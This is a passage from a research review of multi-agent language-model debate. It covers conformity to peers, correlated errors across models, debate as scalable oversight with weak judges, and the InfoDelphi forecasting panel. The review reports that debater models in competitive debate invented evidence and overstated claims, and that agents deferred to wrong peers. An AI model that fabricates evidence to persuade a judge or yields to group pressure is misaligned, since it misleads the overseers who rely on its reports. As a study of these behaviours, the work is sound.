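In one experiment, agents had to choose an answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answers in debate, 65.4% already chose the answer they would eventually give. Among those that changed when reconsidering alone, only 22.3% did. The gap also appeared with Gemma (48.5% and 12.6%) and was smaller with Llama (52.4% and 35.4%). So in many cases, the peers' messages had settled the agent's choice before it wrote its explanation. The explanation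 may still be correct, but it is poor evidence of what changed the agent's answer.

### Unstable answers and stubborn agents

The main experiment used questions on which copies of GPT-4o disagreed, so many of their answers were probably unstable to begin with. Hao and colleagues used a much larger set of questions that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly, and showed each model three peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer. GPT-4o changed its answer in only 5.1% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%.

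Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, measured this instability before applying any pressure. They sampled each model's answer to a question 50 or 100 times, then had a user suggest a new, wrong option. On economics questions, GPT-5.4 switched 5.5% of the time when all its samples had agreed and 21.9% of the time when they had not. The pressure came from a user rather than from peers, but the result suggests why disputed questions produce so many changes.

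Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) found a similar pattern in models from late 2026. Their paper, *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, adapted an experiment by the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give wrong answers. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), Asch's participants followed a unanimous wrong group on about 32% of the critical trials. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou instead asked six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, to choose a missing word in a sentence. They did this 100 times with the model answering alone and 100 times after showing it invented choices from other participants. Comparing the two sets of answers accounts for changes that happen by chance, as the control in Hao and colleagues' experiment does.

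When ten participants chose a word that the model had often written, though not its favourite, the model chose that word 49 percentage points more often on average. This increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average increase was 30 points for words the model had never written but that were close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for words with a very different meaning. More than one word can fit the sentence, so these shifts are not necessarily errors. They show that recent models still follow a group, mainly when its answer is already plausible to the model.

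To discourage agents from following the crowd, Hao and colleagues told them to change their first answer only if they could give a concrete reason why it was wrong. Among the fifth of answers most likely to change, the instruction prevented some new mistakes but also appeared to prevent some corrections. It had no detectable effect on accuracy.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) found the same trade-off between resisting wrong peers and accepting correct ones in 23 open-weight models. They measured how often a model kept a right answer against four wrong peers and how often it accepted a right answer from four correct ones. On a broad exam, the strongest published prompt for resisting wrong peers, which has no information about which peers are right, made models keep right answers 7.9 points more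 often but accept them 15.3 points less often.

Reasoning before answering improved both rates, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. It did not reliably improve either rate in subjects that depend mostly on recall. For those, an agent needs outside evidence, such as a document or a search.

### Disagreement on instruction

Prompts can also make agents argue more without changing their answers, as the forced opposition in Qian's study showed. The main part of that study put the same 50 opinion questions to panels of two or three agents. Some panels mixed GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, some used copies of Terra, and others combined different GPT-5.6 models. All agents answered alone before the debate began.

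On each turn, the prompt could set a tone. A friendly prompt told the agent to look for common ground and concede good points. A hostile one told it to look for weaknesses in every position, including its own, and not to agree merely to reach consensus. A neutral prompt set no tone. Qian then measured agreement and change in five ways, or "layers".

| Layer | What Qian compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
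| A | How far each agent said it agreed with the message it was answering | Strong agreement in 70.7–96.3% of friendly replies and 9.5–19.3% of hostile ones |
| B | Those labels with the ratings of a separate model that read only the text | The same rating in 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | An agent's chosen option before and after a turn, in pairs | A different option in 4.1–5.2% of comparisons |
| D | The probability that open-weight models gave to the option they held, before successive turns | 92.1% to 95.5% for Qwen; 96.3% to 96.9% for Inkling |
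| E | An agent's first option with the one it held on its last turn | The same option in 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

The first two layers show that the hostile instruction changed what the agents wrote as well as how they labelled it. It had much less effect on their answers to the survey question. Similarly, demands for dissent led Arman's Gemini agents only to produce new arguments for the same false claim. Instructed dissent might affect answers more in a hidden-profile task if it led agents to share facts that the others lacked.

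The fourth layer also includes the agents' ratings of their own earlier statements. Even without forced opposition, an objection usually lowered Qwen's rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree".

Agents may have kept their final options for reasons other than weak arguments. Qian counted all pairs of agents, including those that had chosen the same option from the start and had little reason to switch. Qian also told agents not to change their position merely because they were asked to report it, while Hao and colleagues had asked theirs to reconsider. Having already given an answer seems to matter too. Qwen gave the option it held an average probability of 45.9% before its own answer appeared in the discussion and 93.0% afterward.

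Opinion questions also have no answer key, so there is no way to tell whether a change was right. Hao and colleagues could separate corrections from new mistakes because their exam had one. In one of Qian's debates, Terra first said that homosexuality was "not a moral issue". Inkling argued that readers would normally take the survey question to be about the acceptance of gay people and their relationships. Terra agreed and changed its answer to "morally acceptable". That could be good reasoning about the question or deference to a peer.

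Qian attributes Terra's switch to a consideration missing from Terra's own reasoning. Such gaps are probably rare when all agents read the same prompt and share much of their knowledge. Qian therefore suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of instructing them to disagree, but did not test the idea.

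## Panels of different models

Unlike copies of one model, two models from different companies may disagree because one learned something that the other did not. Their disagreement would then be informational, even though both read the same text. Such disagreement can help a panel only if the models often fail on different questions and there is a way to identify which of them is right.

### How often different models share a mistake

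*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. The average across pairs of models was 60% on Helm, where random choice among three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

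Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 75% of the wrong answers to each question and the other two split the rest evenly, two models that choose independently will still agree 59% of the time when both are wrong. The Helm figure therefore shows that models make the same mistakes, but not that they learned them from the same text. The cause makes little difference to a vote, because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the models make.

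Accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. In a regression on the Helm data, two models that were each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed about 14 points more often than two average ones. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 7 points, a shared architecture 8, and high accuracy 5. Accuracy may have this effect because good models fail mainly on questions with tempting wrong answers or faulty answer keys. Models from different companies can also give the same wrong answers. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

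This measure leaves out how often two models miss the same question. Suppose two models each miss 20 of 100 questions. They might both miss 8 and choose the same wrong option on 5 of those, or both miss 16 and choose the same wrong option on 10. The measure is 0.625 either way, but each model is right on 12 of the other's 20 misses in the first case and only 4 in the second. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model missed, which gives 0.16 in the first case and 0.42 in the second. It then corrects for how often other models choose each question's wrong options.

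Other studies from 2026 score each answer as right or wrong and report the ordinary correlation between errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested whether 15 open-weight models could recognise false claims. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge labels for online products.

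| Study | Correlation within a model family | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, four easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro exam | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Mixing families lowered the correlation in every study, but a lower correlation may do little to stop two models from accepting the same false claim. If each accepts a share *p* of false claims and their errors have correlation *r*, both accept the same false claim with probability

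*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 20%, reducing *r* from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers this probability from 9.8% to 8.2%. Reducing *p* to 15% with *r* still at 0.36 lowers it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues measured 9.8% for pairs from one family and 8.9% for mixed pairs. With a second method of reading the models' verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for pairs from one family. Both methods used small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity, so the figures for written answers may differ.

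*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge scored 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge scored higher than the vote, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%, though Kohli could identify that judge only by checking the models' answers against the right ones.

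The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* cast the equivalent of only 2.6 independent votes, yet their combined vote beat every individual judge. Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how much better that member is than the rest, as well as on the number of effective votes.

### What a perfect choice would gain

Chen and colleagues estimate that a perfect choice between two models would remove 18% to 77% of the better model's errors. This is weaker evidence of complementary knowledge than it seems, because the task of saying whether a response contained an error had only two possible answers, so one model had to be right whenever the two disagreed. Even if random guesses replaced the second model's answers, they would be right on about half of the first model's mistakes, and a perfect choice between the two would remove about 50% of the errors.

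Lucky guesses cause the same problem in multiple-choice exams, as Chen's study of many models shows. On 130 graduate-level science questions, the best of 52 models scored 84.6%, and at least one model was right on every question. When Chen put 79 such questions to the models without the answer options, no model got 10 of them right. Free-response mathematics gives a better idea of how often at least one model has the correct answer. The best of 67 models solved 83.6% of 330 problems, while 94.8% of the problems were solved by at least one model.

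In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that pairs of models with more than 60% accuracy on MMLU-Pro disagreed on 16% to 38% of its questions. If two models are equally accurate, each is right on at most half of the questions they disagree on, so always choosing the correct answer when either model has it would raise accuracy by at most 8 to 19 points over either model alone. Yang and Wang attribute the disagreements to systematic differences between models, because the prompts were fixed and the models did not use random sampling. However, Hao and colleagues found that five copies of GPT-4o disagreed on 21% of MMLU-Pro questions, so a disagreement rate alone cannot show that two models have different knowledge.

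The procedures tested captured very little of the possible gain. Chen trained several programs to predict which of 15 models would answer a question correctly, and none reliably beat always using the best model. GPT-5 mini, asked to choose a model for each question, always chose the strongest one. Voting did worse, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. Averaged over all 455 possible trios, a plain vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on MMLU-Pro and 2 points below on the easier benchmarks.

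Mixing models helped when they were about equally good. Chen compared three answers from different models of similar accuracy with three answers from the single best model. The mixed answers won by an average of 2.7 points, and they won in all 60 splits of the data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from one model. On the mathematics problems the advantage was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. This is the most direct evidence here that models with different weights supply right answers that more samples from one model do not, though the benefit is modest.

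### Opponents, consensus seekers and collaborators

A vote uses only the models' answers. Chen and colleagues asked whether two different models could benefit more from their disagreements by discussing them. They argued that the result depends on what the agents are trying to achieve, and defined three incentives.

- In a *competitive* debate, each agent defends an assigned answer, and its payoff is the probability that the judge picks that answer.
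- In a *consensus-seeking* debate, both agents are paid the probability that their answers end up the same.
- In a *collaborative* debate, an agent's payoff is the information that its message adds about the right answer, beyond what the judge already has.

These are payoffs in the theory, but in the experiments they were only instructions in a prompt. Under the collaborative prompt, each agent still had to defend one side, but it also had to look for decisive errors on both sides, adopt the other side's valid points, quote the source and name a possible weakness in its own case.

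Seeking consensus can lose information because agents may drop the points on which they differ. Suppose a judge starts with even odds that the answer 560 to the gem problem contains an error. Both agents report that the number of rubies is right, which the judge treats as 2 to 1 evidence for "no error". One agent adds that twice 140 is 280, not 245, which is 20 to 1 evidence for "error". Together, the messages give odds of 10 to 1 for "error". If the transcript keeps only what both agents said, the odds are 2 to 1 for "no error", and the judge decides wrongly.

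Chen and colleagues prove the general result with the data processing inequality, which applies because the filtered transcript is derived entirely from the full one. An ideal judge, which gives every message its proper weight, makes more errors whenever the discarded points would sometimes have reversed its decision. But a real judge might believe a false objection, and then removing it would help.

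The main experiment used 420 GPT-4 responses, divided equally among maths-problem writing, fact checking and deciding whether a question has an answer. Both debaters and the judge could read the whole task and response, so "missing evidence" here means something the other agent overlooked. The judge ran on the same model as the first debater. The table gives average F2 scores, which combine the share of real errors caught with the share of flagged errors that were real, and give more weight to catching real errors.

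| First debater and judge | Second debater | Better agent alone | Vote | Competitive | Consensus | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 81.5 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral Small | 82.2 | 70.1 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral Small | 81.7 | 69.1 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
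| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 79.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 79.0 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Collaboration scored highest of the three designs in every row but clearly beat the better agent alone in only three rows. The first two rows use the same two models with the judge's role switched. Over ten repetitions with random sampling, collaboration beat the better agent by 2.6 and 2.1 points in those two settings. It beat consensus by 0.6 to 2.6 points in the four settings that Chen and colleagues repeated.

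About 62% of the responses contained an error, so a program that answered "error" every time would get an F2 score of about 89, higher than any debate in the table. On the more balanced F1 score, the same program would get about 77, and the collaborative debates got between 74 and 78. Collaboration may have done well partly because it made the judge more likely to report errors. Competitive debate did badly largely because it missed errors.

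Extra computation does not seem to explain the result. Llama and GPT-4o-mini each gained little from voting over their own repeated answers. At about 14,700 tokens per question, the collaborative debate between them scored higher than a vote among 14 answers from either model. A vote that sampled both models levelled off at an F2 of about 82, even with 28 calls. The results were less clear on mathematics, which was tested with two much smaller models. With 16 calls each, collaboration scored 90.6% on grade-school problems and repeated sampling of the better model scored 90.8%. On harder competition problems, collaboration scored 20.0% and repeated sampling 13.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30, and collaboration scored lower at the smaller budgets.

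There is better evidence that the debaters need different weights. Two copies of GPT-4o-mini scored 80.9 when they collaborated, while one copy working alone scored 82.2. Llama and DeepSeek-R1 each identified 14% of the maths problems that lacked required content when working alone, and 29% when they debated collaboratively. This is consistent with the two models noticing different things, but judging by the percentages, there were probably only about seven such problems.

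### Testing the claimed order

Chen and colleagues also claim to prove that collaboration produces the fewest errors, followed by consensus and then competition, which is no better than having no debate. Part of this order follows from how they score the designs. Each design can have several equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither agent gains by changing only its own. They score competition by its worst equilibrium for the judge, and the other two designs by their best.

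In the worst competitive equilibrium, the debaters' messages are unrelated to the truth, so an ideal judge ignores them and makes as many errors as without a debate. Consensus seekers have an equally useless equilibrium. Two agents that always say "no error" agree every time and collect the highest possible payoff, but give the judge no information. Consensus is therefore no better than competition when both designs are scored by their worst equilibrium. Competition could also be informative in its best equilibrium, as Chen and colleagues accept when they discuss earlier experiments in which it helped.

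This objection applies less to collaboration, because an agent rewarded for information has a reason to provide it. But this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, and the reward does not require honesty. An agent that always named the wrong answer would be rewarded as much as one that always named the right one, since an ideal judge could reverse its answers. The proof that collaboration beats consensus also compares filtered and unfiltered versions of the same messages, but agents with different incentives would write different messages.

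The theory also doesn't explain how badly competition did. An ideal judge can ignore a debate, so debate should never lower the score, but competitive debate scored below the better single agent in all six settings. Switching the judge from GPT-4o-mini to Llama raised the competitive score from 56.4 to 80.2 with the same two models and the same incentives, so much of the loss came from how the judge handled the arguments. Chen and colleagues found more invented evidence and overconfident claims in the competitive transcripts. Competing models also had to debate every response, even when they agreed, while collaborating models debated only when they disagreed. Competitive scores improved under the same rule but were still lower than collaborative scores every time.

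The advice to ask agents for overlooked evidence is therefore supported by the experiments rather than the proof, and the experiments used models much less capable than those of late 2026.

### Debaters who know more than the judge

Competitive debate had looked much better in 2024, in experiments where the debaters had read something that the judge had not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave two copies of GPT-4-Turbo a science-fiction story of about 7,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, and assigned one answer to each copy. The judge saw only the question and the debate, which was limited to 900 words, but a program marked which quotations came from the story. In the consultancy condition, the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time.

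| What the judge could use | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | not tested |

The debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between a model judge that knew nothing about the story and one that had read it.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models as judges. When only the debaters could read an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all four did best when they read the article themselves. When debaters and judge had the same text, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no reliable difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate than answering directly.

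Both debaters in these experiments had read the same text, which the judge had not, and both usually ran on the same model. They disagreed because the experimenters had assigned them opposite sides, not because they had different information, and they would have disagreed even if both had privately reached the same answer.

Kenton and colleagues compared two ways of advising a judge. In one, a single consultant argued for the answer it considered right. In the other, a debate, one agent did the same and a second had to oppose it. On tasks based on an article the judge couldn't see, judges were more accurate with the consultant, which had chosen the right answer 88% of the time. When the first agent was wrong, judges accepted its answer much less often in the debate, but the opposing agent also made them doubt some right answers.

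Elasky and colleagues later removed the hidden text and the assigned sides, so a critic's objection at least indicated what it had concluded. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected right answers about as often as before.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept the assigned sides but gave the debaters no private text. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar scientific and technical topics before human judges, about half of whom had started with a false belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while a single consultant made no significant difference. The debaters probably knew more than the judges from training alone, so they could still give the judges new information. Still, 57.6% is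 not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The same study also let panels of three to seven judges discuss a debate before deciding. In panels of similar models, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with a wrong answer corrected itself. The pattern reversed in diverse panels, but none of the arrangements significantly improved the accuracy of model judges as a group.

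## Forecasting with evidence divided among agents

Almost all the agents in the earlier experiments could read everything their panel had. InfoDelphi, a forecasting system that Li and colleagues published in July 2026 and revised in December, gives three copies of one model partly different documents. It is named after the Delphi method, in which human experts answer the same questions over several rounds and read a summary of the group's views between rounds. Forecasting is well suited to testing divided evidence because the relevant facts are usually scattered across many documents, and the outcome later shows who was right.

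AI systems already forecast well. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals. Li and colleagues wanted to vary which documents each agent read, not to win such contests, so they used gpt-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and a fixed set of documents.

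### From documents to a forecast

Li and colleagues' main test set, PolyGym, has 250 yes-or-no questions drawn at random from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events. The questions closed between September and December 2025, after the model's training data ended. For each question, a program collected up to 20 documents from before the outcome and removed any that seemed to reveal it, although Li and colleagues don't claim to have caught every leak. Every method reads the same stored documents, so differences in score cannot come from better searching. A second set has 231 questions from an existing benchmark, FutureX, and covers January to June 2026.

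Suppose a question comes with 20 documents. A standard search formula, BM25, ranks them by how well their words match the question, giving rarer words more weight. All three agents see the top ten. The program distributes the other ten among the agents in turn, so they get four, three and three private documents. Each agent therefore reads 13 or 14 of the 20.

Each agent then works alone and writes a probability, a yes-or-no answer and a rationale that must cite a document for each claim. Its instructions are to start from the *base rate*, the share of similar questions that end in "yes". The prompt also includes a warning that questions about whether something will happen by a certain date end in "no" more often than the surrounding discussion suggests.

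In the second round, each agent reads the other two rationales and their citations, but not their probabilities, their yes-or-no answers or the panel's average. The program also adds the full text of every cited document to every agent's prompt, so the other agents see a private document only if its holder cites it. A probability alone would show how sure another agent was, but not which document had made the difference. Withholding the numbers is also meant to prevent the kind of majority-following that Hao and colleagues found in GPT-4o.

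After the agents have revised their forecasts, the program averages them and pulls the average towards 0.30:

final forecast = 0.30 + *w*(average − 0.30).

The weight *w* is 0.5 if the average is above 0.30 and 0.8 if it is below. An average of 0.70 becomes 0.50, and an average of 0.10 becomes 0.14. This *shrinkage* corrects a tendency to be too confident that things will happen. Li and colleagues chose the three numbers (0.30, 0.5 and 0.8) from how forecasts on the PolyGym questions turned out, so only FutureX tests the correction on new questions.

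### The Brier score

The standard measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" counted as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 0.25.

If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score is

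*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is smallest when *q* = *p*, so a forecaster does best by stating the true probability.

The formula also gives the score for forecasting the base rate every time without reading anything. On PolyGym, 58 of the 250 questions resolved "yes", a rate of 0.232, so this strategy scores 0.232 × 0.768 = 0.1782. On FutureX it scores 0.2290. Nobody could know the exact base rates in advance, but a method that reads 20 documents per question should be able to beat these scores.

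### The main results

Li and colleagues compared InfoDelphi with nine other methods, all of which used the full set of documents. The table shows Brier scores for five of them, before and after the same shrinkage.

| Method | PolyGym | PolyGym, shrunk | FutureX | FutureX, shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, step-by-step reasoning | 0.2063 | 0.1738 | 0.2611 | 0.2158 |
| One agent, detailed forecasting prompt | 0.1937 | 0.1665 | 0.2596 | 0.2146 |
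| Five answers to one prompt, averaged | 0.1965 | 0.1706 | 0.2713 | 0.2218 |
| Ten agents and a supervisor | 0.1897 | 0.1651 | 0.2764 | 0.2223 |
| Three agents, standard debate | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.2433 | 0.2064 |
| InfoDelphi | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |
| Base rate every time | 0.1782 | – | 0.2290 | – |

Before shrinkage, InfoDelphi had the best score on both sets, and none of the nine other methods beat the base-rate forecast on either, even though they used the documents and the base-rate forecast did not.

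The paper's headline improvements, 13% on PolyGym and 18% on FutureX, compare InfoDelphi with shrinkage to standard debate without it. InfoDelphi leads by about 9% on both sets when neither method uses shrinkage, but when both do, its lead falls to 4.5% on PolyGym and 2.8% on FutureX, and neither difference is statistically significant. On PolyGym, shrinkage alone improved standard debate by 0.0165, almost as much as InfoDelphi's original lead of 0.0168.

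A single agent that read all the evidence, using the detailed forecasting prompt and shrinkage, was not significantly worse than InfoDelphi on either set. InfoDelphi needs six model calls per question and reads about 17,700 tokens, while a single agent reasoning step by step needs one call and 3,300 tokens.

An average tends to be too cautious when forecasters hold different information, as the example of two agents at 0.7 showed. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) therefore recommends moving such averages further from the base rate, and moving them most when the forecasters' information differs most. Teams that already share what they know need little or no such adjustment, according to *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015). InfoDelphi's averages needed shrinking instead, so the agents' overconfidence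 outweighed any caution that came from averaging separate information. The same correction improved all nine other methods, which had no private evidence.

### Shared documents and correlated errors

Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect divided evidence to help. Let *f* be the share of the documents that all agents read. They assume that each agent's error is a weighted sum:

error = *f* × (error from shared documents) + (1 − *f*) × (error from private documents).

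The first component is the same for every agent and has variance *u*². The second differs between agents and has variance *v*². Assume that the components are all uncorrelated with one another. Two agents' errors then have only the shared component in common, which gives a covariance of *f*²*u*². Each agent's own error variance is *f*²*u*² + (1 − *f*)²*v*². Dividing the first by the second gives

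error correlation = *f*²*u*² / (*f*²*u*² + (1 − *f*)²*v*²).

If *u* and *v* are equal, the correlation is 0.16 at a public share of 0.3, 0.50 at 0.5 and 0.84 at 0.7. It reaches 1 when all documents are shared. By the formula for averages given earlier, averaging should help a panel with a correlation of 0.16 much more than one with 0.84. But Li and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between public shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

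One problem with holding *u* and *v* fixed and equal is that reading fewer documents would make each agent more accurate. An agent's error variance would be *u*² if it read everything but only half of that at a public share of 0.5.

A second version of the model, in the paper's appendix, avoids this. Each document contributes an independent error of the same typical size, and an agent's error is the average over the documents it reads. The correlation between two agents' errors is the share of each agent's documents that are public. When half of the documents are public and three agents split the rest equally, each agent reads 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 of them. Three quarters of the documents each agent reads are public, so the correlation is 0.75.

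Li and colleagues calculate that the average of three such agents has 17% less error variance than the average of three agents that all read a single set of the same size. But agents that all read that single set would miss a third of the documents, whereas the shared-evidence panels in the experiments read all of them. Under the same model, the divided panel has 25% *more* error variance than a panel that reads everything. Each shared document affects all three forecasts and each private one affects only one, so the average gives a shared document three times the weight of a private one. The error would be smallest if every document had equal weight, as it does for an agent that reads them all.

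The table gives the results for three agents at each split. In the second row, the errors from private documents have a correlation of 0.8, as they might among copies of one model.

| | 0.3 public | 0.5 public | 0.7 public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first formula | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| The same, with correlated private errors | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Error correlation, document model | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
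| Error variance of the average, compared with reading everything | 133% | 125% | 115% |

These figures describe the panel before its agents exchange anything. If they then cite every private document, all three have read everything, and the last row becomes 100% for every split. Li and colleagues attribute the flat accuracy to roughly this effect, since every agent has seen the cited documents by the second round and the original split then matters little.

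Other explanations are possible. The documents that BM25 ranks as the best matches are always public, so lowering the public share from 0.5 to 0.3 only makes a few less relevant ones private. The second row shows that the correlation changes little if copies of one model tend to misread different documents in similar ways. A test on 250 questions could also easily miss a difference of a few thousandths in the Brier score.

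The July version of the paper reported that a public share of 0.5 was clearly best. On 375 questions and with a different rule for combining forecasts, the scores were 0.191 at a public share of 0.3, 0.178 at 0.5 and 0.193 with everything shared. The paper concluded that too little shared evidence was as harmful as too much. This pattern disappeared in the revision, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between such settings.

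In the document model, as in Tran and Kiela's argument, even a divided panel that pools its evidence perfectly can only match an agent that reads everything. Any gain from the division itself must therefore come from reducing the effect of flaws in how a language model reads, such as giving one striking document too much weight.

### Testing the cause of the gain

Unlike in standard debate, the agents in InfoDelphi read different documents and don't see one another's probabilities. To separate the effects of these two differences, Li and colleagues ran a panel in which all three agents read all the documents but exchanged only arguments and citations.

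| | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Standard debate: shared evidence, probabilities exchanged | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Shared evidence, probabilities withheld | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| InfoDelphi: divided evidence, probabilities withheld | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

The paper's claim that divided evidence accounts for most of the gain holds on FutureX but not on PolyGym. On FutureX, the panel with divided evidence was significantly better than the panel with shared evidence, and withholding the probabilities made almost no difference. On PolyGym, the two panels did equally well, so the shared panel's advantage over standard debate must come from withholding the probabilities or from some other difference between the procedures, such as the wording of the prompts.

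It isn't clear why the results differ between the two sets of questions. More of the FutureX questions ended in "yes" (about 35%, compared with 23% in the other set), and they concern a later period, but neither difference is an obvious reason for divided evidence to matter more there. Testing a third set would help show whether the FutureX result is typical.

The discussion may not be necessary either. Li and colleagues also averaged the three agents' first-round forecasts, made before any contact, and the result did not differ significantly from that of the full procedure. Choi and colleagues found something similar when they compared debate with voting. Li and colleagues cite the martingale theorem as a reason for dividing the evidence, but the theorem does not cover agents that exchange arguments and documents, as InfoDelphi's do.

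Discussion may have an effect even if a comparison finds no significant difference. On PolyGym, the margin of error for the comparison between InfoDelphi and standard debate, both after shrinkage, was about ±0.008. A real effect of that size would have been larger than InfoDelphi's lead, but the comparison could have missed it.

Dividing the evidence saved some computation. InfoDelphi read 23% fewer input tokens than the same procedure with all documents shared, because each agent started with about two thirds of the documents. On PolyGym, the divided panel performed as well as the shared one while reading fewer tokens.

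### Disagreement after one round

At the start, the three forecasts were about as far apart in panels with shared evidence as in panels with divided evidence. One round of discussion removed about three quarters of the disagreement when evidence was shared, but much less when it was divided.

It is surprising that both kinds of panel began with similar levels of disagreement, since agents that read different documents should differ more. Much of the initial disagreement probably came from random sampling, which was the same in both. An observer who saw only the first forecasts could not have told which panels held private information. The second forecasts were more informative, because differences due to chance should shrink more when agents reconsider than differences based on documents that others have not read.

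But disagreement can also disappear without any exchange of information. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, asked seven models from different companies, including Claude Haiku, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-max, whether the same pieces of code were correct. On the 291 pieces for which every model gave a usable verdict in every round, one round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 39.5% to 95.2%. The majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%.

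Shu then repeated the second round without showing the models any messages, asking them only to take another careful look. On the 280 pieces of code usable in every condition, this raised unanimity from 43.2% to 83.6%, or 79.6% of the increase produced by a full debate. Showing the models each other's verdicts without the reasons produced 91.5% of that increase. So most of the disagreement that debate removed could disappear without persuasion or pressure from the group. The results may differ for the excluded pieces, which were harder and more disputed.

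The same control, having agents reconsider alone, would make the InfoDelphi result easier to interpret. If agents with divided evidence also kept more of their disagreement in that condition, the cause would be what they had read rather than how they responded to one another. How the documents were divided may also matter, since private evidence alone did not preserve disagreement in the July version. Discussion there removed 73% of the variance between forecasts when BM25 chose the shared documents, but 90% to 92% when the program divided the documents at random or gave every agent all of them.

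Nor is preserving it always good. For any set of forecasts on one question,

squared error of the average = average squared error of the agents − variance of their forecasts.

If the agents' individual accuracy stays the same, more disagreement makes their average forecast more accurate. But the average also improves if disagreement falls because the agents that were wrong have corrected themselves.

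### A minority of one

On one PolyGym question, a single agent led the other two to change their forecasts. The question was whether Donald Trump would meet Vladimir Putin by November 30, 2025. The two men had met in Alaska on August 15, before the market opened, so only another meeting would count, and none took place.

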